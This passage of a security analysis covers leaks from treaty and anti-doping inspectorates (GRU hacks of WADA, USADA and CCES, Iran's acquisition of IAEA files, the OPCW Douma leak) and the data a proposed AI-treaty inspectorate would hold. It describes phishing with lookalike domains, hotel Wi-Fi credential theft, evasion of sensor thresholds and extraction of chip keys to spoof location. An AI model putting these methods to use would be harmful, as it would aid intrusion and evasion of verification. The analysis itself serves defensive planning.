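MIVD stopped the operation in The Hague, so it reveals little about what a successful one would have achieved. The team's equipment held traces of earlier, more successful trips, including connections to hotel networks in Lausanne in September 2016 and Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. A photograph also placed one of the men at the Rio Olympics in August 2016. In Malaysia, according to the UK government, Serebriakov targeted the investigation into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was shot down over Ukraine, and the operation was directed at the police and the attorney general's office. The targets in Rio and Lausanne were anti-doping officials.

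The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), in Montreal, coordinates drug testing in sport. Like a treaty inspectorate, it collects confidential data to catch cheating, and its findings can embarrass a government. Its database, ADAMS, holds laboratory results, the whereabouts of nearly 30,000 athletes, and records of therapeutic use exemptions, which allow athletes to take banned substances for medical conditions.

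On July 18, 2016, a WADA investigator reported that the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA's leadership recommended excluding Russia's team from the Rio Games, and sports authorities eventually barred 111 Russian athletes. The hackers began scanning WADA's network for weaknesses on the day the report came out, according to the US Department of Justice.

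In early August the hackers registered two web addresses resembling WADA's. One changed a single letter, and the other replaced an m with the letters r and n, which together look almost like an m on a screen. On August 4, eleven employees received an email that seemed to come from WADA's chief technology officer and asked them to confirm their accounts. About four clicked on the link, and the hackers used their passwords to enter their WADA accounts. On August 9 at least one more employee entered a password after being asked to update some software.

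Someone also broke into the ADAMS account of Yuliya Stepanova, the runner who had helped to expose Russian doping. WADA locked the account after noticing during routine monitoring that another person had used it, according to an August 13 statement reprinted in Infobae's *WADA Confirms Illegal Activity on Yuliya Stepanova's ADAMS Account* (2021). The intruder opened no other athlete's account. But ADAMS holds athletes' whereabouts, so a breach of even one account can endanger a whistleblower.

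Morenets visited Rio in July and again, with Serebriakov, from August 13 to 19, during the Games. While they were there, Ivan Yermakov, an officer in the same unit who supported them remotely, researched a hotel chain that was hosting Olympic and anti-doping officials. Within minutes he also looked up the routers that some of its hotels used and ways to break into them, including automated password guessing.

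On August 19, about 15 hours before the two men left, an anti-doping official of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) logged in to ADAMS from Brazil with an administrator's password. The hackers captured that password and also obtained the official's second set of credentials, which existed only for the Rio Games. They used this access to export large amounts of data on August 29 and September 6.

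WADA had earlier given a different explanation of how the hackers got the password. In its incident report of October 2016, which Infobae's *Cyber Security Update* (2021) reprints, it pointed to phishing emails targeting WADA and IOC accounts before and during the Games. Two years later, the American prosecutors attributed the theft to the Rio trip. They had evidence from the seized equipment by then, so their version is probably better informed, but they did not explain exactly how the Wi-Fi operation yielded the password.

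The hackers also targeted the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA). From August 14 to 18 they made 24,227 attempts to break into one of its websites by entering database commands into the site's input fields, a technique called SQL injection. A senior USADA official then traveled to Rio and worked remotely over Wi-Fi at a hotel and elsewhere. On September 6 the hackers obtained the official's credentials for USADA's email and its VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach the office network from outside. The mailbox held more than 90,000 messages, including summaries of athletes' test results and medications.

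Morenets and Serebriakov had left Rio more than two weeks before this theft. The prosecutors said the trips were meant both to break into Wi-Fi networks and to keep access to them. The team may therefore have left a way in that colleagues later used from Russia, although the indictment does not state this directly.

The Lausanne operation is the clearest example of the method. In mid-September WADA held a conference at a hotel in Lausanne, and a senior official of the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport (CCES), Canada's anti-doping agency, stayed there and used its Wi-Fi. Serebriakov checked into the same hotel on September 18, and Morenets stayed nearby. The next day, while the CCES was publicly condemning the theft from WADA, the two men used the hotel's Wi-Fi to get into the official's laptop. From September 20 their colleagues used the official's credentials to enter the CCES network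 in Canada, where they installed more malware and a tool for extracting hashed passwords. They still had access on October 24, when the CCES took its network offline.

The official had a warning on September 20, when the sent-mail folder contained a message to another sports body's chief medical officer that the official had not written. It included what looked like a malicious link, several obvious spelling mistakes and a garbled version of the official's usual phone signature. It is unclear what the CCES did with this information, but the intruders kept their access for almost five more weeks.

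### What the stolen accounts could not open

The hackers had an administrator's password for ADAMS, but it opened only a separate account area that WADA had created in June 2016 for athletes at the Rio Games. This restriction greatly limited the breach. By October 5, the security company Mandiant had completed more than 90 percent of its investigation and had found no theft from the rest of ADAMS, according to WADA's report in Infobae. The hackers published records of nearly 250 athletes, less than one percent of the roughly 30,000 whose whereabouts were in the database, though they probably copied more than they published.

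The hackers also tried the stolen credentials on 33 USADA systems between September 7 and 14, and failed every time. The indictment does not explain why. The official may have had no access rights to those systems, or they may have required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Neither safeguard would have protected the information in the official's mailbox, and people email confidential information even when the original records are in a well-protected database. An inspectorate that restricts access to its inspection reports also has to stop staff from emailing summaries of them to each other.

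The Canadian case was worse because the intruders moved from a single laptop into the organization's network. They also hacked at least four officials of the international athletics federation in January 2017. A few weeks earlier, they had hacked the head of the medical and anti-doping unit at FIFA, soccer's governing body, and taken more than 100 documents from the official's computer, including laboratory results and contracts with testing laboratories. The US Department of Justice attributed the athletics federation and FIFA intrusions to malware and did not mention any travel by the intruders.

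WADA contained the theft better than it detected it. Its monitoring had caught the break-in to Stepanova's account in August, but the intruder used the Rio account repeatedly from August 25 to September 12, and WADA learned of the theft only when the hackers published the first records. A login with the correct password of an official who works with the data every day is much harder to recognize as an intrusion than an unexpected login to a famous whistleblower's account. Still, two very large exports should have attracted attention.

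That day WADA shut down all the Rio accounts, deactivated dormant accounts elsewhere in the system and increased its monitoring. It also disabled the "forgot password" function, which Yermakov had researched six weeks earlier. WADA could have taken these sensible measures just as easily in August, after the Stepanova incident.

### Inspectors on the road

Travel was one weak point in these operations. The passwords that gave the hackers access to the best material, in ADAMS and in the USADA mailbox, belonged to officials who were traveling. Senior people with broad access go to conferences and major events, where they need to keep working, and conference organizers publicize where and when they will be there. The hackers also got many passwords from people at their desks. About four of the eleven WADA employees who received the August 4 email clicked on its link, and as far as is known they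 were not in Rio.

Inspectors travel even more than anti-doping officials, and they have less choice about where they go. They often stay in the country they are inspecting, whose intelligence service can find out which hotel they are using and may be able to get its cooperation. A host government would not have to send officers abroad and book rooms, as the GRU had to do in Switzerland.

An inspectorate can reduce this risk fairly cheaply. Inspectors can carry laptops that contain only what they need for one visit, and technicians can examine and wipe the laptops afterward. Inspectors can connect through a phone instead of the hotel's Wi-Fi, although this helps less in a country whose government controls the phone network. Logins can require a physical security key that works only with the genuine website, so that a stolen password is useless by itself. None of this protects a laptop already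 infected with malware, since the intruder can wait for the inspector to log in. The accounts that inspectors use abroad should therefore not have access to files on countries other than the one they are visiting.

### Altered leaks

On September 12, 2016, records from ADAMS began to appear on the website of the "Fancy Bears' Hack Team", which presented itself as a group of activists. According to the US Department of Justice, the group was a front for the GRU, and Unit 74455 managed at least some of its accounts. Data from USADA followed in October and from the CCES in December. In all, the group published private information about athletes from almost 30 countries.

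Most of the published records concerned therapeutic use exemptions. The athletes had followed the rules, but the hackers described the documents as proof that Americans were doping. The site listed athletes' names, nationalities and sports, along with diagnoses such as attention deficit disorder. Even an accurate record could mislead readers, who saw a banned substance next to a famous name and might not know that a doctor and an anti-doping body had approved its use.

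Some of the records were also false. In October WADA announced that not all of the published data matched its own (BBC, *Fancy Bears doping data 'may have been changed' says Wada*). In November it told its board that the group had apparently altered 18 documents (Canadian Running, *Russian hackers leaked false athlete medical information according to WADA officials*). American prosecutors later wrote that "many" of the WADA documents differed from the originals. These statements may refer to the same 18 documents or to more, so the scale of the falsification is uncertain.

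The group sought publicity by contacting about 186 reporters by email and Twitter between 2016 and 2018, according to the US Department of Justice. In its emails, it asked only that they name the group in their articles and send it a link. When some reporters asked for exclusive material, the group promised it. One reporter wanted the right of first refusal on all future leaks and suggested keywords for searching the stolen files. The reporters had a legitimate interest in how sport handles drugs, but the arrangement gave the hackers wide coverage from outlets that readers trusted more than an anonymous website.

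An altered leak can harm an inspectorate more than a genuine one because, besides revealing secrets, it can make people doubt the inspectorate's findings, and the inspectorate cannot easily correct it. The obvious way for WADA to prove that a document was false would have been to publish the real one, which would have exposed an athlete's medical record. If WADA only denied that the document was accurate, the public had to take its word. Once people know that a leak is partly false, they may also dismiss the true parts, which helps anyone whose misconduct the stolen files do show.

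Intruders at the OPCW could have used the same tactic, although there is no evidence that the team in The Hague planned to. Hackers could, for example, have stolen the laboratory report on the Salisbury poison, changed the sample's reported purity or the name of a compound, and published the altered report among dozens of genuine documents, which would have made it credible. The OPCW would then have had to explain the difference in public, while its confidentiality rules prevented it from releasing the original without permission.

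Digital signatures would help to some extent. If an inspectorate signs every final report, a journalist can check a leaked copy that still has its signature. But hackers can remove the signature and claim that the document is an early draft. Independent results are more useful in a dispute. If several designated laboratories analyze the same sample and keep their own results, a forger who changes one report has to explain why the others disagree.

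## Leaks through insiders, member states and inspected states

The hackers in Rio and Lausanne had to steal passwords from traveling officials to read data, but many of the people an inspectorate deals with can get its data without stealing passwords. The inspectorate recruits staff from its member states, some of which are rivals, and must report to their governments. Its inspectors also work in buildings that the inspected party controls.

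Encryption does not prevent leaks by people who are authorized to read the data. An analyst who assesses Iran's nuclear program has to be able to open the Iranian file, and can then print it, photograph the screen or remember what it says.

### Staff from rival states

Employees of an inspectorate promise to serve only the organization, but they keep their nationality, and their home governments can put pressure on them or their families. Many people can have legitimate access to inspection data. Iran, citing the IAEA's annual safeguards report, counted 125 inspectors in the agency's office for Iran at the end of 2024.

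An inspected state can defend itself by refusing particular inspectors. Iran withdrew its approval of several in response to what it called a political action by three European states on the IAEA's Board, and argued that it could not be expected to fully trust inspectors from such states. The IAEA complained that losing experienced inspectors undermined its work. A state can use this right to exclude a suspected spy or an expert who asks good questions, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. In January 2012, Iran's foreign ministry accused IAEA inspectors of giving Iranian scientists' names to terrorist groups, according to a Press TV report quoted by the blog emptywheel.

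An AI inspectorate would probably have a worse version of this problem. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, so each country would presumably want its own citizens among the inspectors of the other's data centers.

### The IAEA documents in Tehran

In May 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006, when the agency was investigating signs that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons (Norman and Rasmussen, *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes*, 2022). Senior military, government and nuclear officials circulated the reports, wrote notes on them in Persian and discussed how to respond.

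The clearest example is the leak of an internal IAEA report on a plant near Arak that produced heavy water, a coolant for a type of reactor that can make plutonium for bombs. Iran's intelligence service sent the report to senior officials on May 19, 2004, three days before an IAEA inspection. Ynet reported that it contained satellite images, open-source evidence and 18 questions the inspectors planned to ask. Ali Shamkhani, then the defense minister, received scans of 27 pages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran nuclear files Mossad seized in 2018 included stolen IAEA records*.

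Iran also had a 114-page set of IAEA reports on its uranium conversion work and on nuclear material from China. The set went to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of the suspected weapons program. A senior official pressed Fakhrizadeh for a "scenario" to explain why a mining company's registration records had changed. According to the records, the company closed in December 2001, but another document ordered officials to change the date to May 2003. With the later date, Iran could tell the IAEA that a civilian company had developed a uranium mine. Intelligence officials and former IAEA officials said the mine was meant to supply a weapons program.

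This leak damaged verification because inspectors test a government's honesty partly by asking about things they already know. Suppose they have a satellite image of one suspicious building but have never noticed a second. A government that doesn't know this has to guess how much to admit, and a wrong guess exposes it. After reading the file, it can admit to the first building, remove the equipment from the second and appear cooperative. David Albright, a former inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, made much the same point to the newspaper. The government's answers would match the evidence, so the inspectors would have no obvious reason to suspect a leak.

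It is unclear how much Iran gained. The cover stories did not stop the IAEA from later concluding that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003, but they may have delayed that conclusion or protected activities that the agency never found.

Nearly all of these details depend on files supplied by Israeli intelligence. Israeli agents took more than 100,000 documents from a Tehran archive in January 2018. The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers* reports that the newspaper said it got access to the files from an intelligence agency of a Middle Eastern country that opposes Iran's nuclear program. AFP's *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog* (2022) reported that Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, published eight of the files on May 31, 2022. *PM Bennett on Iranian FM's remarks in Davos* (2022), from the Israeli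 Prime Minister's Office, quotes a note to Fakhrizadeh, attributed to Iran's defense minister, about the need for a "comprehensive cover story".

Israel had an obvious motive for making the accusations, which Williams and Murphy, writing for Reuters, thought looked like part of a campaign to dissuade the major powers from renewing the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran calls the whole archive a fabrication, and its foreign minister dismissed the spying charge as "lies, lots of lies", according to The Media Line. A former IAEA official told The Wall Street Journal that the agency's documents were authentic. This is good evidence that they came from the IAEA, but it does not show that Iran had them. The evidence that Iran had them is the Persian notes and Israel's account of where it found the papers.

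The IAEA made the accusation itself three years later, telling member states in a confidential report of May 31, 2025, that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential agency documents. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the documents included questions for upcoming inspections, and the agency did not explain how Iran got them.

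On June 9 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that this was "bad" and incompatible with a spirit of cooperation, Murphy reported for Reuters. Grossi said it dated from "a few years ago". When asked whether the documents were originally Iranian ones that Israel had seized and passed to the agency, he answered "No" and added that the IAEA received documents from member states and also had its own assessments.

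That answer shows that Grossi was talking about the agency's own documents, but not whether the proof that Iran had them came from Israel. Albright and colleagues wrote that the IAEA has the entire Iranian archive, so the 2025 statement may not be independent of the 2022 article. "A few years ago" is also an odd way to describe 2004, and Grossi may have meant a later theft or the date when the agency found out. Still, the IAEA's statement makes the basic claim considerably more credible because the agency, unlike a newspaper, can compare a suspected copy with its own files.

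Iran replied on June 3, before Grossi's press conference, in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran called the agency's language "slanderous", complained that the agency had presented no proof and demanded that it withdraw the accusation. Iran offered no other explanation for the documents. It also argued that the rest of the report relied on data that Israel had fabricated.

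Nobody has publicly explained how the documents left the IAEA. The Iranian officials credited only "intelligence methods", which could mean a recruited employee, a friendly diplomat, a hacked computer or a search of an inspector's luggage. Few people outside the agency would normally see a list of inspection questions before the inspection, so a source on the staff, or an inspector's papers or laptop, seems somewhat more likely than a leak from a member government.

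### Phones and laptops in Iran

In May 2011 diplomats in Vienna said the agency was investigating whether Iranian officials had tampered with inspectors' phones and laptops. According to the Associated Press' *Diplomats* (2011), the inspectors had reported "unusual events" in the first three months of the year involving equipment they had left unattended. One diplomat said the cases ranged from definite incidents to mere suppositions.

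Inspectors could not take their phones into the enrichment plants. An agency official said they sealed the phones in seamless paper envelopes and wrote across the seal so that they would notice if anyone opened one. They locked their laptops in bags or sealed them in the same way, and sometimes left them in hotel rooms at the end of the day. The most forthcoming diplomat claimed that the Iranians had found a way around these measures but did not know how they had done it.

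Olli Heinonen, who had led the agency's Iran investigation until the previous year, said the laptops were encrypted and the phones held little sensitive material. He speculated that the aim might instead have been to plant spyware that would infect the network in Vienna when the inspectors returned. Encryption offers little protection against someone who alters the machine, for example by hiding a keystroke recorder inside it, and waits for the owner to type the password.

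The evidence for tampering is thin. All three diplomats were anonymous, two of them confirmed only the essence of the story, and the IAEA declined to comment then and has not published any findings. But Iran had the opportunity, because inspectors were there every other week and it controlled the buildings they worked in and the entrances. In 2021 the IAEA acknowledged "some incidents" during security checks of its inspectors at one Iranian facility and told Iran that they were unacceptable, according to Crisis Group (2021). Iran explained that it had tightened security after events at the site. Security checks give the host a legitimate reason to separate inspectors from their belongings.

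### The Douma documents

The best-documented insider case centers on OPCW inspectors who disagreed with their employer. In March 2019, the organization's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. About ten weeks later, a website run by critics of that finding published an internal paper by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson. The paper argued that two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. In 2023, OPCW investigators attributed the attack to the Syrian air force.

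The Director-General ordered an inquiry into the leak. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) told member states that two outside investigators had helped with it. They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic evidence. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two main figures Inspectors A and B. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), which is very critical of both men, identifies them as Henderson and Brendan Whelan.

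Henderson had helped the mission in Syria without being a member of it, and the OPCW later assigned him to inventory the Highly Protected information on the cylinders. According to the investigators, the leak then happened as follows.

1. In July 2018 Henderson contacted companies about an engineering study without permission. The team leader told him to stop contacting outsiders.
2. In August he asked professors at a university to help, and told them that the OPCW was officially engaging them.
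3. In September he obtained written authorization from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction. He promised to share only open-source material.
4. He gave the professors a USB drive. A forensic examination found Highly Protected documents and images on it. He also exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account.
5. He showed the finished paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents.

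Whelan had been a member of the mission and helped write its interim report. The investigators found that he continued to discuss Highly Protected information with former colleagues after he left the OPCW in August 2018. He knew about Henderson's paper before it appeared online, although Henderson finished it more than five months after Whelan left.

After a seven-month investigation, the OPCW judged both men's breaches deliberate and serious, but it could not show that either had sent the paper to the website, or identify who had. It said both had refused to cooperate, and Henderson would not name the people who had seen the paper.

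The two men describe the affair as a scientific dispute that the OPCW suppressed. In a statement summarized by the United Nations (2020), Henderson said the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened. He rejected the label of whistleblower, praised the organization's staff and asked for the dispute to be resolved through "the rigors of science and engineering". In October 2019 Whelan, using the pseudonym Alex, presented his case to a panel convened by the Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers. The foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019) accuses the OPCW of excluding many of the Douma inspectors from the final report. WikiLeaks then published ten documents over several weeks.

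The OPCW replied that the two had seen only part of the evidence, since the mission did most of its analysis in the seven months after they stopped working on it. The Courage Foundation's *Additional background information regarding the OPCW FFM investigation* argues that the later work did not resolve the scientific problems raised in the original draft. It also says that somebody leaked a draft OPCW letter addressed to Whelan to discredit him.

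Whelan appealed against his censure to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. According to Whelan (2026), the tribunal ordered the OPCW to reverse the censure and pay him damages. Al-Bab puts the award at 20,000 euros, compared with the 350,000 he initially wanted. Al-Bab also notes that the tribunal ruled on the disciplinary procedure, not on what happened in Douma. The ruling weakens the OPCW's case against Whelan on procedure but does not affect the forensic evidence from Henderson's USB drive.

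Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, benefited from the leak and may have seen the paper early. On April 26, 2019, more than two weeks before publication, it sent the OPCW a letter with very similar arguments about the cylinders, according to Al-Bab. Russian engineers could also have reached those arguments on their own.

After the investigation, the OPCW made confidentiality training compulsory for all staff, required them to sign a statement each year that they know the rules, and began to review those rules. These measures may help with carelessness, but both men had signed secrecy agreements and presumably knew what they were not allowed to do. A formal way to attach a dissenting opinion to a report might have been more useful, because it would have given them less reason to take their objections outside the organization.

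### Reports that governments pass on

Governments also leak, so often that reporters in Vienna treat it as routine. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) appeared on the same day as the confidential report it describes. A year later, the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) quoted another confidential report, in which the agency said it could not give the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. These reports go to all member states, so any of dozens of delegations could have shown them to a journalist.

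IAEA reports marked "For official use only" often stay secret only briefly. The agency has posted its September 2025 report on Iran on its own website with the marking still on it. Iran Watch, a private research site, has posted the November 2025 report (IAEA, 2025), which has the same marking.

The main argument for these leaks is that governments use the reports to justify sanctions, and voters and independent experts cannot judge those decisions without reading them. Albright and colleagues published a detailed critique of the May 2025 report within six days, including what they thought it had left out. Official channels are slow. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* reported that the agency had no formal system for requesting records. The Board had decided in 1996 to release its documents after two years,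 but it had never announced the decision.

The main argument against such leaks is that the leaker chooses what the public sees. In April 2018, the day after the Dutch stopped the Russian team in The Hague, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report on the Salisbury poisoning. The report mentioned traces of BZ, a chemical that Western armies had used, and Lavrov suggested that BZ was the real poison. According to Al-Bab, the OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratories' work. The result Lavrov quoted was genuine but misleading without the rest of the file.

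Leaks can also discourage states from sharing information. The IAEA relies increasingly on material from other governments. After the Associated Press obtained a leaked graph, the Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that careless handling of governments' material would seriously damage the agency's credibility. Inspected states also object to leaks. Iran's ambassador in Vienna threatened to sue over one leaked report, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

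There is a stronger case for publishing Board reports than most inspection data. Iran receives the reports about itself, and it answered the one of May 31, 2025 within three days, so it learns nothing new about what the inspectors know when a newspaper covers them. The value of the Arak questions, by contrast, depended on Iran not having seen them. The IAEA could therefore publish most Board reports immediately, with any commercial details removed, and concentrate on protecting working files. It would need the Board's consent, and an inspected government that prefers to keep criticism quiet might object.

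### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who gains | What leaves | Controls that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee working for a government | That government | Planned questions, assessments, names of sources | Vetting, limits on what each employee may read, records of who opened which file |
| Employee who disputes a finding | Opponents of the finding | Drafts, measurements, internal emails | A formal way to dissent, blocked USB ports, rules on contact with former staff |
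| Member government | That government and its allies, sometimes the public | Board reports, laboratory results | Less detail in circulated reports, individually marked copies, early publication |
| Inspected party's premises | The inspected party | Contents of phones and laptops, perhaps access to headquarters | Devices with data for one visit only, tamper-evident seals, examination after each trip |

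The inspectors' plans are the most damaging material to leak, but they are also fairly easy to protect because they need to stay secret only briefly. Iran reportedly had the Arak questions three days early. If inspectors finish their list of questions the evening before a visit and show it to only a few colleagues, a spy is less likely to obtain it, and the inspected state has less time to move equipment or invent a story.

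Individually marked copies are more useful against governments. The inspectorate gives each delegation a version with tiny differences in wording or spacing. If a passage appears in the press, the inspectorate can check whose copy it matches. A careful leaker can defeat this by paraphrasing or by comparing copies with another delegation. The OPCW can discipline an employee who leaks, but identifying a government may not help much, because the inspectorate still has to send it the next report.

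## What an AI inspectorate would hold and who would want it

An AI inspectorate might have even less say than the OPCW over who receives its data. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the technical body that runs inspections would have to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that both could check compliance themselves. No such body exists, so any account of what it would hold is an inference from proposals like this one and from the outside evaluators who already work inside AI companies.

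### What the proposals would collect

The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each country would update its list at least every 90 days and announce any planned transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead.

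Before a training run of more than 10^22 operations, the country would also have to submit all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the run's size. The inspectorate's staff could review this material at the training site or through an approved secure channel, and a log would record their access. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building, but the inspectorate could request copies of the model during training and at the end. Most of these models would be weaker than the leading ones, because the draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. An agreement with a higher limit would let the inspectorate request copies of more valuable models.

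*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what chips are doing. The three technical ones are chips that log traces of their own activity, taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues want machines to analyze the technical data confidentially, and they treat the theft of models, data and code as the main danger to confidentiality. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

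Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose verification hardware inside data centers, plus a separate data center that all sides have checked and that can run computations without revealing the inputs. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centers at little cost, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. If these assumptions hold, inspectors would need data on far more buildings, some of them military.

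Some of the data would come from outside the data centers. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest a global monitoring network that draws on power grids, chip exports, cloud usage patterns, and readings that companies volunteer.

An inspectorate would also hold information about people. Under the draft treaty, it would run a confidential channel for whistleblowers, coordinate interviews with AI researchers and track where some of them work. It would receive reports from researchers who had accidentally discovered something the treaty bans, and so would accumulate the ideas the treaty is meant to suppress.

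### The inventory

The proposals imply roughly the following inventory. The durations are rough estimates, since nobody has ever run such an inspectorate.

| Item | Who would want it | What they could do with it | How long it stays sensitive | Where it is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and locations | Rival militaries, chip smugglers | Choose military targets, steal chips in transit | Years for locations, months for exact numbers | Copies held by governments |
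| Building and network plans | Saboteurs, hackers | Find the cable or cooling pump that the site depends on | Life of the building | Inspectors' laptops, headquarters |
| Power and network readings | Rival states, the inspected party | See when a site is busy, learn what the sensors miss | Months | Link between the site and headquarters |
| Training logs | Competing developers | Copy settings that worked and skip those that failed | A year or two | Review at the site |
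| Training code | Competing developers, states that are behind | Copy the methods | A year or two | Reviewers' notes and memories |
| Model weights | Competitors, spies, criminals | Run the model, remove its safeguards | Until equally good models are freely available | Copies sent to the inspectorate |
| Test results and test questions | Competitors, investors, the inspected party | Compare rivals, prepare a model to pass | Results until publication, questions until retirement | Headquarters, reports to governments |
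| Security weaknesses found | Any hacker | Break into the site | Until the operator fixes them | Headquarters, between the report and the repair |
| Device keys | The inspected party, saboteurs | Fake readings or locations, perhaps switch off chips | Until the inspectorate replaces them | Devices inside the inspected building |
| Names of whistleblowers | The inspected party | Retaliate | Decades | The reporting channel |
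| Reports of banned discoveries | States and companies planning to cheat | Continue the research | Until the idea is widely known | Transfer from the national agency |

The locations of chips are partly known already. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, and that sites ten times larger are hard to hide because of their size and power use. A rival would therefore learn most from an inspectorate's register about smaller sites and exact chip counts. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange similar information under the START I treaty of 1991, including the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. But a hacker who stole an inspectorate's register could sell it to a country that had declared nothing in return.

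A satellite image may show the cooling equipment on the roof, but building plans could also reveal which pump the whole site depends on.

Device keys are tiny, but stealing them can make much of the other data worthless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that prove their location remotely. Servers around the world send the chip a message, and its response time limits how far away it can be. The chip uses a private key to show that the answer comes from it. If the owner extracts that key, another device can answer from the declared data center while the chip runs somewhere else. The draft treaty also allows mechanisms that disable chips remotely. A saboteur who gained control of these might be able to shut down a country's data centers, which would do far more immediate damage than copying its secrets.

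Training methods are difficult to protect because, as the American research organization RAND notes, they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. An inspector who has read a company's code will remember the important parts. The inspector may also be tempted to leave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A rival company could therefore legally hire an inspector for several times the old salary. A secrecy agreement would only partly help, because it is hard to prove where a new colleague's idea came from.

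The inspected party would mostly want to learn what inspectors can detect, as Iran apparently did with the Arak questions. Suppose the sensors at a data center with 100,000 H100s cannot account for 2 percent of the computing, and inspectors ignore discrepancies below that level. An operator who knows this can run a secret project on 2,000 chips, which at half their top speed would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Without knowing the margin, the operator would have to guess and might get caught. The inspectorate should therefore protect its alarm thresholds as carefully as anything the company hands over.

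### A model and its fingerprint

The items in the inventory also differ enormously in size. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. A file of one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. The file's SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, about 60 billion times less.

The 2-terabyte file fits on a drive an inspector could carry in a pocket. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, so a monitoring system has a reasonable chance of detecting the transfer. A thief who gets the file can run the model without paying for its training, retrain it to remove its safeguards, or search it for weaknesses.

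The thief would still need substantial hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them, more than the 16 that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. But storing each weight in one byte instead of two, usually with little loss of quality, would reduce the number to 13.

For some checks, the inspectorate could keep a model's fingerprint, a string of 64 letters and digits, instead of the model file. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint. A thief could use it only to recognize the model, for instance to confirm that a file bought from another hacker is an exact copy or that two data centers are running the same version.

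### Aggregation

Some records are fairly harmless separately but very sensitive together. Security specialists call this problem aggregation.

If a country had declared 40 data centers, a spy who saw one entry in the register might learn that a building holds 20,000 chips, which a satellite analyst had probably guessed. With all 40 entries, the spy could add up the country's computing power. The transfer notices would show where it is growing and who supplies it. The network plans would show which sites could train a model together, the sensor readings would show which sites are busy, and the training reports would show who is using them. A large data center with few inspection reports is quite likely to be military, because the draft treaty allows foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites.

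Anyone who knows the total can also calculate how quickly a country could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at the precision that the draft uses for counting, so 100,000 of them running at half that speed would reach the limit in less than six hours. The other parties want this figure so that they know how little warning they would have if the country broke the agreement. A general planning an attack on the country's data centers would want it too, along with the list of sites.

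Scher and colleagues see this as partly an advantage. They want countries to concentrate their chips in declared facilities, in part so that other countries could disable the chips if somebody tried to build a superintelligence. This may well deter cheating, but it also gives every inspected country, even one that fully intends to comply, a reason to worry about who reads the register.

Storing the records separately would not prevent aggregation, because the inspectorate has to combine them to do its job. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center registers what its chips have been doing and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. If developers can spread one run across many sites, inspectors have to do this calculation across all of them. Under the draft treaty, the inspectorate would send all its data to Washington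 and Beijing, so the result would exist in at least three places.

That leaves the inspectors at the site as the main filter. After a short-notice visit to a suspected site, they would pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. A detail they leave out of their report cannot leak from headquarters, but analysts also cannot go back to it if it turns out to matter.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

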